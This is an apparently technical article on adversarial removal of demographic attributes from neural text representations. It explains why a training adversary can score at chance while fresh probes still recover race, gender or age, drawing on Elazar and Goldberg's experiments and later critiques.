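# Adversarial concept removal: why a training adversary can fall to chance while the attribute stays recoverable

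## What it means to hide an attribute, and how an adversary is trained to do it

Adversarial concept removal trains a neural network to produce internal vectors that do not reveal a chosen attribute of the input, such as the gender or race of the person who wrote a text. It trains two models against each other, an encoder that turns each input into a vector and an adversary that predicts the attribute from that vector. Training improves the adversary's predictions while changing the encoder to make them worse. Researchers in fairness and privacy began using the method around 2015, and an adversary that did no better than guessing looked like evidence that the attribute was gone. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, recovered the attribute by training new classifiers on the finished vectors. Later researchers have tried to strengthen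 the adversary or have replaced it with methods that come with a proof.

The motive for hiding an attribute is usually fairness. A bank may want a credit score that ignores race, and an employer may want a program that screens applications without regard to race. Leaving race out of the inputs is not enough, because other inputs correlate with it. Text is especially difficult because wording can predict an author's age, gender and race.

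### The terms, with a tweet classifier as the example

Elazar and Goldberg used a harmless stand-in for such systems, a program that predicts whether the mood of a tweet is positive or negative. Its *encoder* reads the words of the tweet, x, and outputs a list of numbers, h, called the *representation*. (Their encoder is an LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time and updates a running state; h is the final state.) The *task classifier*, a small network with one hidden layer, predicts the mood, y, from h. The program should ignore the author's race, so race is the *protected attribute*, Z. In their data Z has two values, and the labels are a proxy because they come from a model that infers the author's group from location and wording.

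Predicting a tweet's mood doesn't require knowing the author's race. But mood depends on wording, and wording differs between varieties of English, so h may encode race as well as mood.

Designers remove Z from h, and not just from the final prediction, because if h carries no information about Z, nothing that a later classifier computes from h alone can depend on Z. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, point out that one party can therefore make the representation safe while another builds the best predictor it can on top.

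To find out whether h carries race, a researcher trains a *probe*, a classifier that takes h and predicts Z. For a *fresh probe*, the researcher trains the classifier from scratch after the encoder's training has ended and scores it only on tweets outside the probe's training set. Elazar and Goldberg call this an "attacker". *Chance* is the accuracy of always guessing the most common value, which is 50% when two values are equally common. *Leakage* is the margin by which a fresh probe beats chance. On evenly split data, a fresh probe that is right 58% of the time shows 8 percentage points of leakage. A probe that is right 42% of the time is just as informative, since reversing its answers gives 58%.

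### Three claims of different strength

A statement that the representation hides race can mean any of the following:

- This classifier fails. One particular probe, which somebody trained once and in one way, does not beat chance.
- No classifier in some family succeeds. Every logistic regression, say, or every network of a given shape, does no better with h than with a constant guess.
- The representation is independent of the attribute. The distribution of h is the same in both groups, so no classifier of any kind could succeed.

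If the representation is independent of the attribute, every family of probes fails to recover the attribute, and if a family fails, so does each probe in it. Neither converse is true. An experiment with one probe directly supports only the weakest claim, that this particular probe fails, because a probe can fail when the attribute is absent, when the probe is too simple, or when its training went badly.

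A small invented example shows how wide the gap can be. Suppose h consists of two independent fair bits, and Z equals 1 exactly when the bits differ. Neither bit alone helps predict Z. A logistic regression converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, and here it minimizes average log loss by predicting 50% for every tweet. The two groups have the same average h, which is what matters for linear predictors. A network with one hidden layer, however, can compute Z without error.

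### Total information and usable information

Two quantities put numbers on these claims. The older one is Shannon's *mutual information*. The entropy H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before anyone looks at h, in bits, and the conditional entropy H(Z | h) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Mutual information is the difference:

I(h; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

The mutual information between h and Z is zero exactly when they are independent, so requiring it to be zero is the strongest of the three claims. It also ignores how much computation is needed to recover Z from h. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of intercepted encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because unlimited computation would decrypt them, though a reader with ordinary computing power learns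 almost nothing from them.

Their alternative, *predictive V-information*, fixes a family V of classifiers in advance. Each classifier f in V outputs a probability for every value of Z, either with access to h or without it. Its loss on one case is −log of the probability it gave to the true value, the usual log loss or cross-entropy. Then:

- H_V(Z) is the lowest expected loss that any f in V can reach without h.
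- H_V(Z | h) is the lowest expected loss that any f in V can reach with h.
- I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h).

V-information is thus how much better the best classifier in V can predict the attribute with h than without it. The definition requires that a classifier in V be able to ignore h and give the same answer every time, a condition Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. Without this condition, access to h could make predictions worse.

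If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. If h and Z are independent, V-information is zero for every V. When Z is discrete and V is a family of neural networks ending in a softmax layer (which turns scores into probabilities), H_V(Z) equals the ordinary entropy, so V-information cannot exceed mutual information. In the two-bit case, the mutual information is one bit, while the V-information is zero when V is logistic regression and one bit when V is a large enough class of networks with a hidden layer. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) restates the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding can combine high total information with low usable information.

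Computation on h can raise its V-information about Z, as decryption does, but it cannot raise its mutual information with Z, by a theorem called the data processing inequality. This difference is important for attribute removal because a few more layers may let simple classifiers recover race from a representation that previously gave them no information about it. V-information is also much easier to measure. For families of limited complexity, Xu and colleagues prove that the error of an estimate from N samples typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, whereas estimators of mutual information do badly on long vectors.

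*Guardedness* is the corresponding yes-or-no condition. Elazar and Goldberg define it by accuracy: an attribute is guarded if nobody can train a classifier that predicts it from h better than chance, and otherwise it has leaked. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing attributes with linear algebra, gives a more careful definition that specifies both the family and the loss. Under that definition, h guards Z against a family if no predictor in the family can use h to get a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. For cross-entropy, this is equivalent to I_V(h → Z) being zero. A representation can guard race against every logistic regression but not against a small network, so calling an attribute guarded means little without naming the family.

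### Chance accuracy can leave information behind

The choice between accuracy and log loss also matters. Suppose that 90% of people have Z = 1, and that the representation contains one bit, B, which is 0 for half of the people and 1 for the other half. Of those with B = 0, 80% have Z = 1, as does everyone with B = 1.

The most accurate classifier that sees B guesses Z = 1 in both halves. It is right 80% of the time in one half and 100% in the other, or 90% overall. Always guessing Z = 1 without seeing B is just as accurate, so by the accuracy criterion B leaks nothing about Z.

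Yet B says plenty about Z. Anyone with B = 1 certainly has Z = 1, and for anyone with B = 0 the probability of being in the minority has doubled, from 10% to 20%. In bits:

- H(Z) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469
- H(Z | B) = ½ × 0.722 + ½ × 0 ≈ 0.361
- I(B; Z) ≈ 0.469 − 0.361 ≈ 0.11

The 0.722 is the entropy of an 80/20 split, and the zero is the entropy of the half in which Z is certain. A probe scored by log loss would detect these 0.11 bits, because its score improves when its predicted probability moves from 90% to 80% or 100%, even though its best guess stays the same.

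The example depends on the 90/10 split. When the two values of Z are equally common, chance accuracy is one half. The best guess for any given h is right with probability at least one half, so the average over all h can equal one half only if both values are equally likely for every h. On balanced data, then, chance accuracy for the *best possible* classifier implies that Z is independent of h. Elazar and Goldberg balanced their data, so the example doesn't apply to their results. However, their classifier may have been far from the best possible one, in which case its chance accuracy would not imply independence.

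### Training against an adversary

A *training adversary* is a probe that trains at the same time as the encoder. Write θ_E, θ_c and θ_a for the parameters of the encoder, the task classifier and the adversary. Let L_task be the cross-entropy of the task classifier on the mood y, and L_adv the cross-entropy of the adversary on race, Z. The objective has two parts:

- The adversary's parameters θ_a should minimise L_adv.
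- The parameters θ_E and θ_c should minimise L_task − λ · L_adv.

The minus sign rewards the encoder for a high adversary loss, and the weight λ sets how much this counts relative to predicting mood well. The task term is necessary because without it, as Edwards and Storkey note, the encoder has the trivial solution of outputting the same vector for every input.

One set of parameters lowers L_adv while another raises it, so the goal is a saddle point and not an ordinary minimum. Edwards and Storkey approached it by strict alternation, with one gradient step for the adversary, then one for everything else. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, had already found a way to update everything in a single pass, and it became a standard device. They put a *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the adversary. On the way forward the layer passes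 h along unchanged. On the way back it multiplies the gradient by −λ. With μ for the learning rate, one step of training makes these changes:

- adversary: θ_a ← θ_a − μ · ∂L_adv/∂θ_a
- task classifier: θ_c ← θ_c − μ · ∂L_task/∂θ_c
- encoder: θ_E ← θ_E − μ · (∂L_task/∂θ_E − λ · ∂L_adv/∂θ_E)

The adversary and the task classifier follow ordinary gradient descent. Only the encoder sees the flipped sign.

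This example works through one such step in a single dimension. The encoder has one weight, w = 0.5, and for a tweet with input value 1 it outputs h = 0.5. The adversary has one weight, v = 2, and computes the probability of Z = 1 by applying the logistic function to v·h = 1, which gives 0.731. The true value is Z = 1, so this prediction is fairly good. The error signal is 0.731 − 1 = −0.269. The gradient of L_adv is therefore −0.269 × 0.5 = −0.134 with respect to v, and −0.269 × 2 = −0.538 with respect to h. We assume that the gradient of the task loss with respect to h is −0.30, so a larger h would help predict mood. The learning rate is 0.1.

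The adversary improves slightly as v moves from 2 to about 2.013. With λ = 1, the reversal layer turns the gradient of −0.538 into +0.538, and the encoder adds the task gradient, giving −0.30 + 0.538 = +0.238. The encoder's weight therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.476. If the same tweet appears again, the adversary gives the true value a probability of 0.723, down from 0.731. Its prediction is worse despite the improvement in v because h shrank.

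With λ = 0.5, the reversed gradient is only +0.269, too small to cancel the task gradient. The sum is −0.031, so the encoder's weight rises to 0.503 and race becomes slightly easier to predict. Without the reversal, both gradients would raise the weight, and the encoder's update would make the adversary's prediction easier.

Early in training, before the adversary has learned anything, its gradients are mostly noise. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore raised λ from 0 towards 1 using λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the fraction of training completed. λ reaches about 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 at the halfway mark. In the follow-up paper, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), the layer multiplies the gradient by −1 and λ weights the adversary's loss instead. The encoder receives the same gradient either way, but in the second version a small λ also slows the adversary's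 learning.

The idea of training against a predictor predates its use for fairness. Edwards and Storkey trace it to Schmidhuber, who used it in 1991 to learn codes whose components are independent of one another. Ganin and Lempitsky wanted a classifier that learns from labelled images from one source and works on unlabelled images from another. Their Z was the source of the image, and they hid it to improve accuracy on the unlabelled images. In one test, the labelled images were digits on plain backgrounds, and the unlabelled ones were the same digits over patches of colour photographs. Accuracy on the unlabelled images rose from 57% to 81%. For that purpose, it hardly mattered whether some other classifier could still tell the two sources apart.

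Edwards and Storkey made hiding an attribute a goal in itself. They removed gender from census records used to predict income, race from hospital records used to predict readmission, and overlaid text from photographs of faces.

### What the game promises in the ideal case

In *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017) worked out what this training achieves if everything goes perfectly. Their game has the same three players, but the encoder also receives Z as an input. For example, an encoder that receives the information that a photograph was taken in poor light can correct for it.

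For a fixed encoder, the adversary's expected cross-entropy is the sum of H(Z | h), the uncertainty about Z that remains once h is known, and the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the adversary's predicted probabilities and the true ones. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the adversary outputs the true probability of Z given h. The best possible adversary therefore has an expected loss of exactly H(Z | h).

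When the task classifier is also at its optimum, substituting that loss into the encoder's objective means the encoder minimises H(y | h) − λ · H(Z | h). Since I(h; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) and the data fix H(Z), raising H(Z | h) is the same as lowering the mutual information between the representation and race. The ideal game therefore pushes towards independence, the strongest of the three claims.

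Even so, it guarantees only a minimum of a weighted sum, where the mutual information need not be zero. Xie and colleagues note that if the attribute is irrelevant to the task, as lighting is to a person's identity, both terms can reach their best values together and λ makes no difference. But when the attribute helps with the task, as age or gender may help to predict savings, the terms conflict and λ determines how much of the attribute stays.

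The proof also needs strong assumptions. The networks must have unlimited capacity, and the expectations must be taken over the true data distribution, not a training sample. Most importantly, the adversary must be optimal for the current encoder. If it is not, the Kullback–Leibler gap is above zero, and the encoder can raise the adversary's loss by widening that gap without changing H(Z | h).

Researchers did not expect to meet that last condition. Ganin and Lempitsky write that the domain classifier's loss estimates the difference between two distributions, provided that the classifier was trained optimally. Edwards and Storkey call a global optimum in the inner loop "unrealistic" and describe their alternating updates as a heuristic without a formal guarantee of convergence. They also note that a very good adversary gives the encoder weak gradients, while a poor one gives it uninformative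 gradients. It sometimes helped to freeze the adversary when its accuracy rose above about 90% and to freeze the encoder when the adversary's accuracy fell below about 60%. Capacity was also a problem for Xie and colleagues, who found in a translation experiment that a feedforward adversary did not work and had to use an LSTM.

V-information describes a more realistic case, in which the adversary is only the best of its own family. Xu and colleagues show that adversarial training then minimises I_V(h → Z), where V is the set of functions that the adversary's architecture can express. This doesn't guarantee that the attribute is hidden from other families. They trained representations against each of three families (a distance-weighted vote over the training examples, a two-layer network and a three-layer network) and attacked each representation with all three, on three datasets common in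 fairness research. A representation usually hid the attribute best from the family it was trained against. In one case, a two-layer network reached an AUC of 0.857 on a representation trained against the distance-weighted vote. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 would mean no information. Because the adversary and the attacker had different architectures, this result doesn't show whether an attacker can also recover the attribute when the two share an architecture.

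### How researchers checked the result before 2018

The early papers tested for success in different ways. Edwards and Storkey measured the fairness of the final decisions as the difference between the groups in the share of people who receive a positive prediction. They proved that no classifier in a suitable family can produce a larger difference than the best discriminator in that family could find. Their method offered a better compromise between accuracy and fairness than an earlier one based on clustering. However, the difference in decisions describes only one classifier, so it does not show whether another could predict gender from the same vectors.

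Xie and colleagues did train a separate classifier. On three fairness datasets, a logistic regression predicted age or gender from the representation about as well as always guessing the majority value. This is better evidence than the adversary's own score, but it has two weaknesses. Logistic regression is a weaker family of classifier than the three-layer network they used as the adversary. They also compared accuracy with the majority rate, and the 0.11-bit example passes that comparison. Their test on faces was less reassuring. Accuracy at identifying the lighting condition fell from 96% on the raw images to 57% on the representation, which they count as successful filtering. But a uniform guess among the five conditions would be right 20% of the time, so unless one condition dominated the test images, the representation still contained a good deal of information about the lighting.

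Work on text checked removal less thoroughly. Several groups used adversaries to remove information about a text's language or domain, mainly to improve transfer from one language or domain to another, and Elazar and Goldberg observe that these groups did not directly measure what a classifier could still recover. Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, explicitly aimed for privacy. They used the method of Ganin and colleagues to obscure characteristics of authors, and they reported increased privacy on two tasks. According to Elazar and Goldberg, they reported only the training adversary's accuracy on the hidden attributes and trained no second classifier to verify it. Elazar and Goldberg did train a second classifier, and it could still predict race when the adversary's accuracy was at chance.

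## The 2018 experiment: fresh classifiers recover what the adversary missed

Elazar and Goldberg needed texts labeled with both a task label and a protected attribute. They knew of no suitable public data on hiring or credit, so they built two tasks from Twitter. The sentiment task uses labels derived from the emojis in each tweet. In the *mention task*, the network predicts whether a tweet mentions another user. They deleted the emojis and user names that revealed the labels.

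The race labels come from a corpus of 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users. Elazar and Goldberg kept only tweets that the labelling model had assigned to African-American English or Standard American English with a probability above 80%. Because that model uses the words of the tweet, race is unusually easy to predict from text here. The gender and age labels come from PAN16, which has up to 1,000 tweets from each of 436 users. Its annotators relied mainly on LinkedIn profiles. Elazar and Goldberg divided these users into two age groups, 18 to 34 and 35 or over.

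The training sets contain 166,000 tweets for race and 160,000 for gender or age. Each comes with a development set of 10,000 tweets. Accuracies below are on the development sets unless stated otherwise. Both labels are balanced, so chance accuracy is 50%. Knowing a tweet's mood does not help in guessing its author's race.

The LSTM encoder has 300 units. The adversary and the fresh probe have the same architecture, with one hidden layer of 300 units, so the probe has no advantage in size. The probe also trains on the same tweets as the adversary and is evaluated on the same development set. Elazar and Goldberg call this the "worst possible scenario for the attacker", because the probe has to learn from the same vectors that the encoder was trained to remove the attribute from.

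In an appendix they connect guardedness to fairness. If h is independent of race, the share of positive predictions must be the same in both groups, a condition called demographic parity. Independence does not guarantee equality of odds, which requires equal shares of positive predictions among tweets with the same true mood, although they claim it does on balanced data. Suppose h equals the true mood for one group and a coin flip for the other. Half of each group then has h = 1, so h is independent of the group, but a classifier that outputs h is always right about one group and right half the time about the other.

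### What the fresh probe recovered

A network trained directly to predict race from these tweets reached 83.9% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for gender and 64.8% for age. When an encoder was trained only on sentiment, without an adversary, a fresh probe could still predict race from its vectors with 64.5% accuracy, even though sentiment and race were uncorrelated in the training data. Leakage was higher from DeepMoji, a public encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis. Probes on its vectors reached 84.7% for race and about 67% for both gender and age.

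Elazar and Goldberg then added the adversary. Its accuracy soon fell to around 50% and stayed there for the rest of training. After 50 passes through the data, it was 49.0% for race on the sentiment task. They then froze the encoder and trained a fresh probe, which reached 56.0%. On 10,000 balanced tweets, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so sampling variation in the development set cannot plausibly explain a result six points above chance.

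The other combinations of task and attribute gave similar results:

| Task and attribute | Task accuracy, without → with adversary | Fresh probe, without adversary | Fresh probe, with adversary | Reported gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4% → 64.7% | 64.5% | 56.0% | 5.0 |
| Mention, race | 81.2% → 81.5% | 71.5% | 63.1% | 9.2 |
| Mention, gender | 77.5% → 75.6% | 60.1% | 58.5% | 8.0 |
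| Mention, age | 74.7% → 72.5% | 59.4% | 57.3% | 6.9 |

Adversarial training reduced leakage, but by very different amounts. It removed 8.5 of the 14.5 points by which the probe had exceeded chance on race in the sentiment task. For gender, it removed only 1.6 of 10.1 points, although the adversary's accuracy was about as close to chance.

Elazar and Goldberg calculate the gap in the last column as the probe's distance from 50% minus the adversary's, whether the accuracies are above or below 50%. For race on the sentiment task, the probe's 56.0% is 6.0 points from chance and the adversary's 49.0% is 1.0 point from chance, so the gap is 5.0 points, not the 7.0 that subtracting the accuracies would give. By the same calculation, the adversary in the mention and race experiment must have been 3.9 points from chance, which is further than "around 50%" suggests. A small gap also doesn't mean that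 leakage is low. In a later run on gender, the gap was only 1.6 points because the adversary itself was 4.0 points from chance, while the probe was 5.6 points away.

### The test on unseen tweets

Elazar and Goldberg also tested how well an attacker could recover race from the encoder trained on the sentiment task, using 166,000 tweets left out of the adversarial training. The attacker's accuracy was 59.7% on these tweets, up from 56.0% on the 10,000 development tweets. They write that they expected the attacker to do better on unseen tweets, presumably because the encoder had not been trained to hide race in them. But the encoder had not been trained on the development tweets either, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the increase.

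Their description doesn't make clear whether they applied the old probe to the new tweets or trained another one on part of them. If they applied the old probe, the result shows that what it had learned also works on new tweets from the same corpus. If they trained another, the result shows that the new tweets' vectors contain information about race, but not that the same classifier can recover it from both sets.

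Training and scoring a new probe on tweets the encoder had not trained on would make the figures easier to reconcile. The original probe learned from tweets the encoder had trained on but was scored on tweets it had not. If race shows up slightly differently in the vectors for the two sets of tweets, the original 56.0% understates what a probe can recover from new tweets. This is an inference, but another result, on the training tweets, supports it.

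Researchers have since found leftover information in very different data. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity, using an adversary to discourage the encoding of other sample attributes. A logistic regression trained afterwards still recovered considerable information about those attributes. Fresh probes do not always succeed, though. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, applied gradient reversal to the language model Llama-3.1-8B while training it to summarise hospital stays. Separate probes for the patient's recorded race fell close to chance on the targeted vector, but did substantially better on an average of the model's vectors over the whole prompt, which the adversary had never received as input.

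### Attempts to strengthen the adversary

If the adversary was simply too weak, a stronger one should have closed the gap. Elazar and Goldberg widened its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 while keeping the probe at 300. They also varied λ, the weight on defeating the adversary, between 0.5 and 5. A third approach was to train k adversaries at once, each from a different random start, in the hope that each would find a different trace of the attribute. The encoder and task classifier then minimise

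L_task − λ · (L_adv,1 + L_adv,2 + … + L_adv,k)

The table gives the fresh probe's distance from 50%, in percentage points. Each row below the second changes one setting of the standard adversary. The last column comes from a separate experiment on unbalanced data.

| Setting | Race (sentiment) | Gender (mention) | Age (mention) | Race, unbalanced (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 14.5 | 10.1 | 9.4 | 23.5 |
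| Standard: one adversary, 300 units, λ = 1 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 10.6 |
| 500 units | 6.7 | 8.1 | 4.3 | 13.8 |
| 1,000 units | 7.1 | 8.9 | 6.3 | 18.4 |
| 2,000 units | 8.1 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| 5,000 units | 6.2 | 5.6 | 10.2 | 19.4 |
| 8,000 units | 7.1 | 5.4 | 9.8 | 18.7 |
| λ = 0.5 | 6.8 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 15.5 |
| λ = 1.5 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 6.8 | 18.2 |
| λ = 2 | 7.3 | −7.2 | 8.5 | 12.1 |
| λ = 3 | 10.2 | 6.4 | −6.3 | 12.0 |
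| λ = 5 | task failed | 6.5 | 3.2 | task failed |
| 2 adversaries | 7.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 20.8 |
| 3 adversaries | 6.5 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 17.9 |
| 5 adversaries | 4.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 8.6 |

Elazar and Goldberg conclude that all the methods help to some extent, which is generous for race. On the balanced data, every change except the ensemble of five either increased leakage of race or stopped the network from learning the task. The changes worked better for gender, where only the adversary with 1,000 units did worse than the standard one. For age, the adversaries with 5,000 and 8,000 units left more leakage than training with no adversary, while halving λ reduced leakage. These results don't suggest that leakage falls steadily as the adversary gets larger or is given more weight.

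The ensemble of five adversaries was the only change that helped in every column. It may have worked partly because five adversaries whose gradients agree push on the encoder as hard as one adversary with λ = 5. But variety among the adversaries probably mattered too, since sentiment accuracy stayed at 50% with one adversary at λ = 5, while with five adversaries it reached 63.8% and the encoder leaked less. Training was still fragile. With five adversaries, the task classifier was no better than chance for the first five passes through the data, and with ten it never learned the task.

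They tried several other changes:

- resetting the adversary's weights at regular intervals
- training the adversary alone for a while before letting its gradients reach the encoder
- adding hidden layers to the adversary
- adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, to the encoder and its output

None of these improved on the results in the table, nor did combinations such as an ensemble of larger adversaries. The best entries in the table probably also overstate how well those settings work. The paper gives one figure per setting and doesn't report how much it varies between random starts, so the lowest of a dozen figures is partly due to luck.

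The unbalanced experiment resembles a real hiring problem more closely, because the attribute now helps with the task. In Elazar and Goldberg's example of such a split, 80% of the positive tweets come from one group and 80% of the negative tweets from the other, so an encoder can improve its sentiment predictions by encoding race. They still trained and tested the probe on balanced data, since otherwise it could have scored well by detecting sentiment in the vectors. Without an adversary, the probe beat chance by 23.5 points and sentiment accuracy was 79.5%. One adversary reduced these figures to 10.6 points and 76.8%, and five reduced them to 8.6 points and 71.5%. All the other settings in which the model could learn the task leaked more than the single standard adversary.

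Two entries in the table are negative, meaning the probe did worse than chance. With λ = 2, the gender probe was right only 42.8% of the time. Elazar and Goldberg count this as 7.2 points of leakage, but only someone with labelled examples from the development set would know to reverse the probe's answers. The probe had learned a pattern in the training vectors that was wrong more often than right on other tweets, which is another sign that a rule learned from one set of vectors may not work on another.

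### Where the remaining information came from

One possible explanation is that the encoder overfit, learning to remove race only from the tweets it trained on. Elazar and Goldberg tested this by training a probe on 90% of the training tweets and scoring it on the remaining 10%. If the encoder had removed these attributes from its training data, the probe should have scored about 50%. Instead it reached 64.3% for race on the mention task and 58.1% for gender. It scored about 62% for race on the sentiment task, higher than the 56.0% on the development set. The encoder therefore had not fully removed race even from the tweets it trained on.

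They also asked which part of the encoder was responsible. The encoder looks up a vector for each word in a table, the *embedding matrix*, and passes these vectors to the LSTM, its recurrent part. Elazar and Goldberg took a leaky encoder, which they had trained without an adversary, and a better guarded one, which they had trained against five, and exchanged their parts:

| | Leaky embeddings | Guarded embeddings |
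|---|---|---|
| Leaky recurrent part | 64.5% | 67.8% |
| Guarded recurrent part | 59.3% | 54.8% |

The guarded recurrent part lowered the probe's accuracy with either set of embeddings. The guarded embeddings lowered it only when paired with the recurrent part they were trained with, and they made race easier to recover when paired with the leaky recurrent part. Elazar and Goldberg conclude that the recurrent part causes most of the leakage. The mixed encoders combine parts that were never trained together, which could distort the comparison, but new task classifiers still predicted sentiment from their vectors with 65.4% and 60.9% accuracy, close to the original encoders' 67.5% and 63.8%.

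To examine the words more closely, they trained ten encoders with the standard adversary from different random starts, then trained one probe on each encoder. At least nine of the ten probes agreed on 946 of the development tweets, and the majority was right on 776 of these. If each probe had been right 56% of the time independently of the others, at least nine would have agreed on only about 300 tweets in 10,000. The probes were therefore responding to the same cues, some of which are easy to spot, such as "Naw", "Bestfrand" and the missing words in "Going over Bae house".

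Elazar and Goldberg suspected that such words survive because they are rare. A rare word's embedding receives few updates during training, so it may continue to identify one group. They found that the words in consistently classified tweets were significantly rarer than those in tweets on which the probes split evenly. This fits their explanation but does not test it directly, since they did not vary word frequency and measure the effect on leakage.

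### Do the probes work on new people?

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, question what the 2018 probes learned. A probe uses any correlation it can find, and they distinguish correlations that hold in most contexts, such as the phrase "as a mother" for gender, from those that hold only in one domain or arise by chance in a finite sample. They argue that only the first kind would bias the model's decisions once it is in use.

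They repeated the experiments on gender and age with the original code, but not those on race. From the PAN16 training data they set aside 10,000 tweets whose authors do not appear in the training set. They then applied the trained probes, without retraining them, to this set and to other collections:

| Test data | Age, without adversary | Age, with adversary | Gender, without adversary | Gender, with adversary |
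|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN16 tweets by new authors | 67.86% | 53.45% | 56.79% | 53.74% |
| Tweets by 100 other authors | – | – | 50.92% | 52.57% |
| Crowdflower tweets | – | – | 51.63% | 50.74% |
| Blogs | 50.63% | 55.12% | 50.85% | 49.95% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.03% | 50.26% | 50.44% | 49.28% |
| Other social media | 50.32% | 50.16% | 50.34% | 48.34% |

Most results outside PAN16 are close to chance, even for encoders trained without an adversary. Barrett and colleagues infer that the leakage consists of spurious correlations in a small sample that do not hold even for new tweets from the same domain.

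The table does not quite support such a strong statement. The probes still beat chance on PAN16 authors who were absent from their training data, and Barrett and colleagues mark both results as statistically significant. They also trained ten more probes on random halves of the training data, and on the same new authors these beat chance by an average of 5.3 points for age and 3.7 for gender. For age, they had no second Twitter collection to test. For gender, the 52.57% accuracy on the 100 other authors comes from almost 50,000 tweets. Chance would be very unlikely to produce that accuracy if the tweets were independent, but they are not, because they come from only 100 authors, so the result is weak evidence either way. The age probe's 55.12% accuracy on blogs is a clear exception, and it occurred after adversarial training.

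The small number of people also affects the PAN16 test. In the 2018 experiments, the collection averages about 390 tweets per author, so 10,000 tweets may come from only a few dozen people. A handful of authors who write like the other group could move the result by several points.

Two further checks are weaker evidence than the transfer tests. Barrett and colleagues evaluated the probes on PAN16 tweets with randomly shuffled attribute labels and found accuracies near 50%. Any probe would score about that against random labels, whatever it had learned, so the result gives little support to their claim that the models are not overly expressive. They also showed 28 people the tweets whose authors' gender the probes had predicted most confidently. The participants could not tell the men's tweets from the women's, so the cues were not obvious to people, but a classifier can use cues that people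 miss.

The largest limitation is that Barrett and colleagues did not train new probes on the vectors of the new texts. An old probe can fail because these vectors contain no information about gender or because they contain it in a different form, so its failure does not establish that the attribute is absent. The negative entries in the 2018 results show that a probe's rule can even reverse between two sets of tweets from the same collection.

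The 59.7% result shows that race, as the corpus labels it, remained recoverable on tweets that took no part in the adversarial training. It does not resolve Barrett and colleagues' objection. The corpus has millions of users, and its race labels depend partly on the words themselves, so cues that helped to produce the labels will probably predict them again in any new sample from it. The result is not evidence that gender or age probes trained on 436 people work on people outside that group, or that the race probe would work on another corpus with self-reported labels.

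The 2019 tests do not undo the central comparison either, in which an adversary and a fresh probe of the same architecture were given the same vectors and only the probe beat chance. Barrett and colleagues call their results "orthogonal" to the finding that adversarial training does not always remove an attribute. Their criticism applies to the further inference from leakage to discrimination. A probe that beats chance shows that the attribute is available in h, but the task classifier may not use it. A probe's failure on new texts also does not establish that the model's decisions on them would be unbiased, though Barrett and colleagues draw that conclusion. Comparing those decisions between men and women would test for bias directly, and training new probes on texts by people the encoder has never seen would show whether the attribute is still recoverable.

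## How an adversary can sit at chance while the attribute stays readable

Elazar and Goldberg's adversary scored 49.0% on race, while a newly trained probe of the same architecture scored 56.0% on the same vectors. This can happen because the adversary's loss depends both on how much the representation reveals about the attribute and on how well the adversary uses that information, and the training log records only their combined effect.

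### Two ways to raise the adversary's loss

Write p(Z | h) for the true probability of each value of Z given h, and q(Z | h) for the adversary's prediction. The adversary's expected cross-entropy is the average of −log q(Z | h). Adding and subtracting log p(Z | h) splits it into two parts:

L_adv = E[−log p(Z | h)] + E[log p(Z | h) − log q(Z | h)]

L_adv = H(Z | h) + E[KL(p(Z | h) ‖ q(Z | h))]

These are the entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence that appear in the ideal game. The encoder can raise the entropy by removing information about Z, or raise the divergence by changing h so that the adversary's predictions become wrong.

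The loss alone doesn't show which of these happened. If Z has two equally common values, an adversary that answers 50% for every tweet has a loss of 1 bit, whether h contains nothing about Z, which makes 50% the correct answer, or determines Z completely. Only a loss above 1 bit shows that some of it comes from bad predictions, because H(Z | h) cannot exceed 1 bit.

An encoder can raise the adversary's loss more by making it wrong than by removing information. Suppose that Z is +1 or −1, the encoder outputs h = Z, and the adversary gives the true value a probability of 90%. Its loss is 0.15 bits. If the encoder outputs 0 for every input, a logistic adversary without a constant term gives each value 50%, and its loss rises to 1 bit. If the encoder outputs −Z, the adversary gives the true value only 10% and its loss rises to 3.32 bits, although h reveals Z as completely as before. The adversary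 will soon correct its mistake, but the encoder's gradient is computed with the adversary's current weights and doesn't account for that correction.

In *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) also point out that the encoder minimizes only a lower bound on the mutual information between h and Z. The bound is H(Z) − L_adv, because L_adv is never below H(Z | h). Lowering this bound does not necessarily lower the mutual information. When the loss reaches 1 bit on balanced data, the bound is zero, which is uninformative because mutual information is never negative. Moyer and colleagues suggest that suboptimal adversaries may cause some of the remaining error in adversarial methods, and that training the adversaries for longer might help.

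### A two-parameter example that never settles

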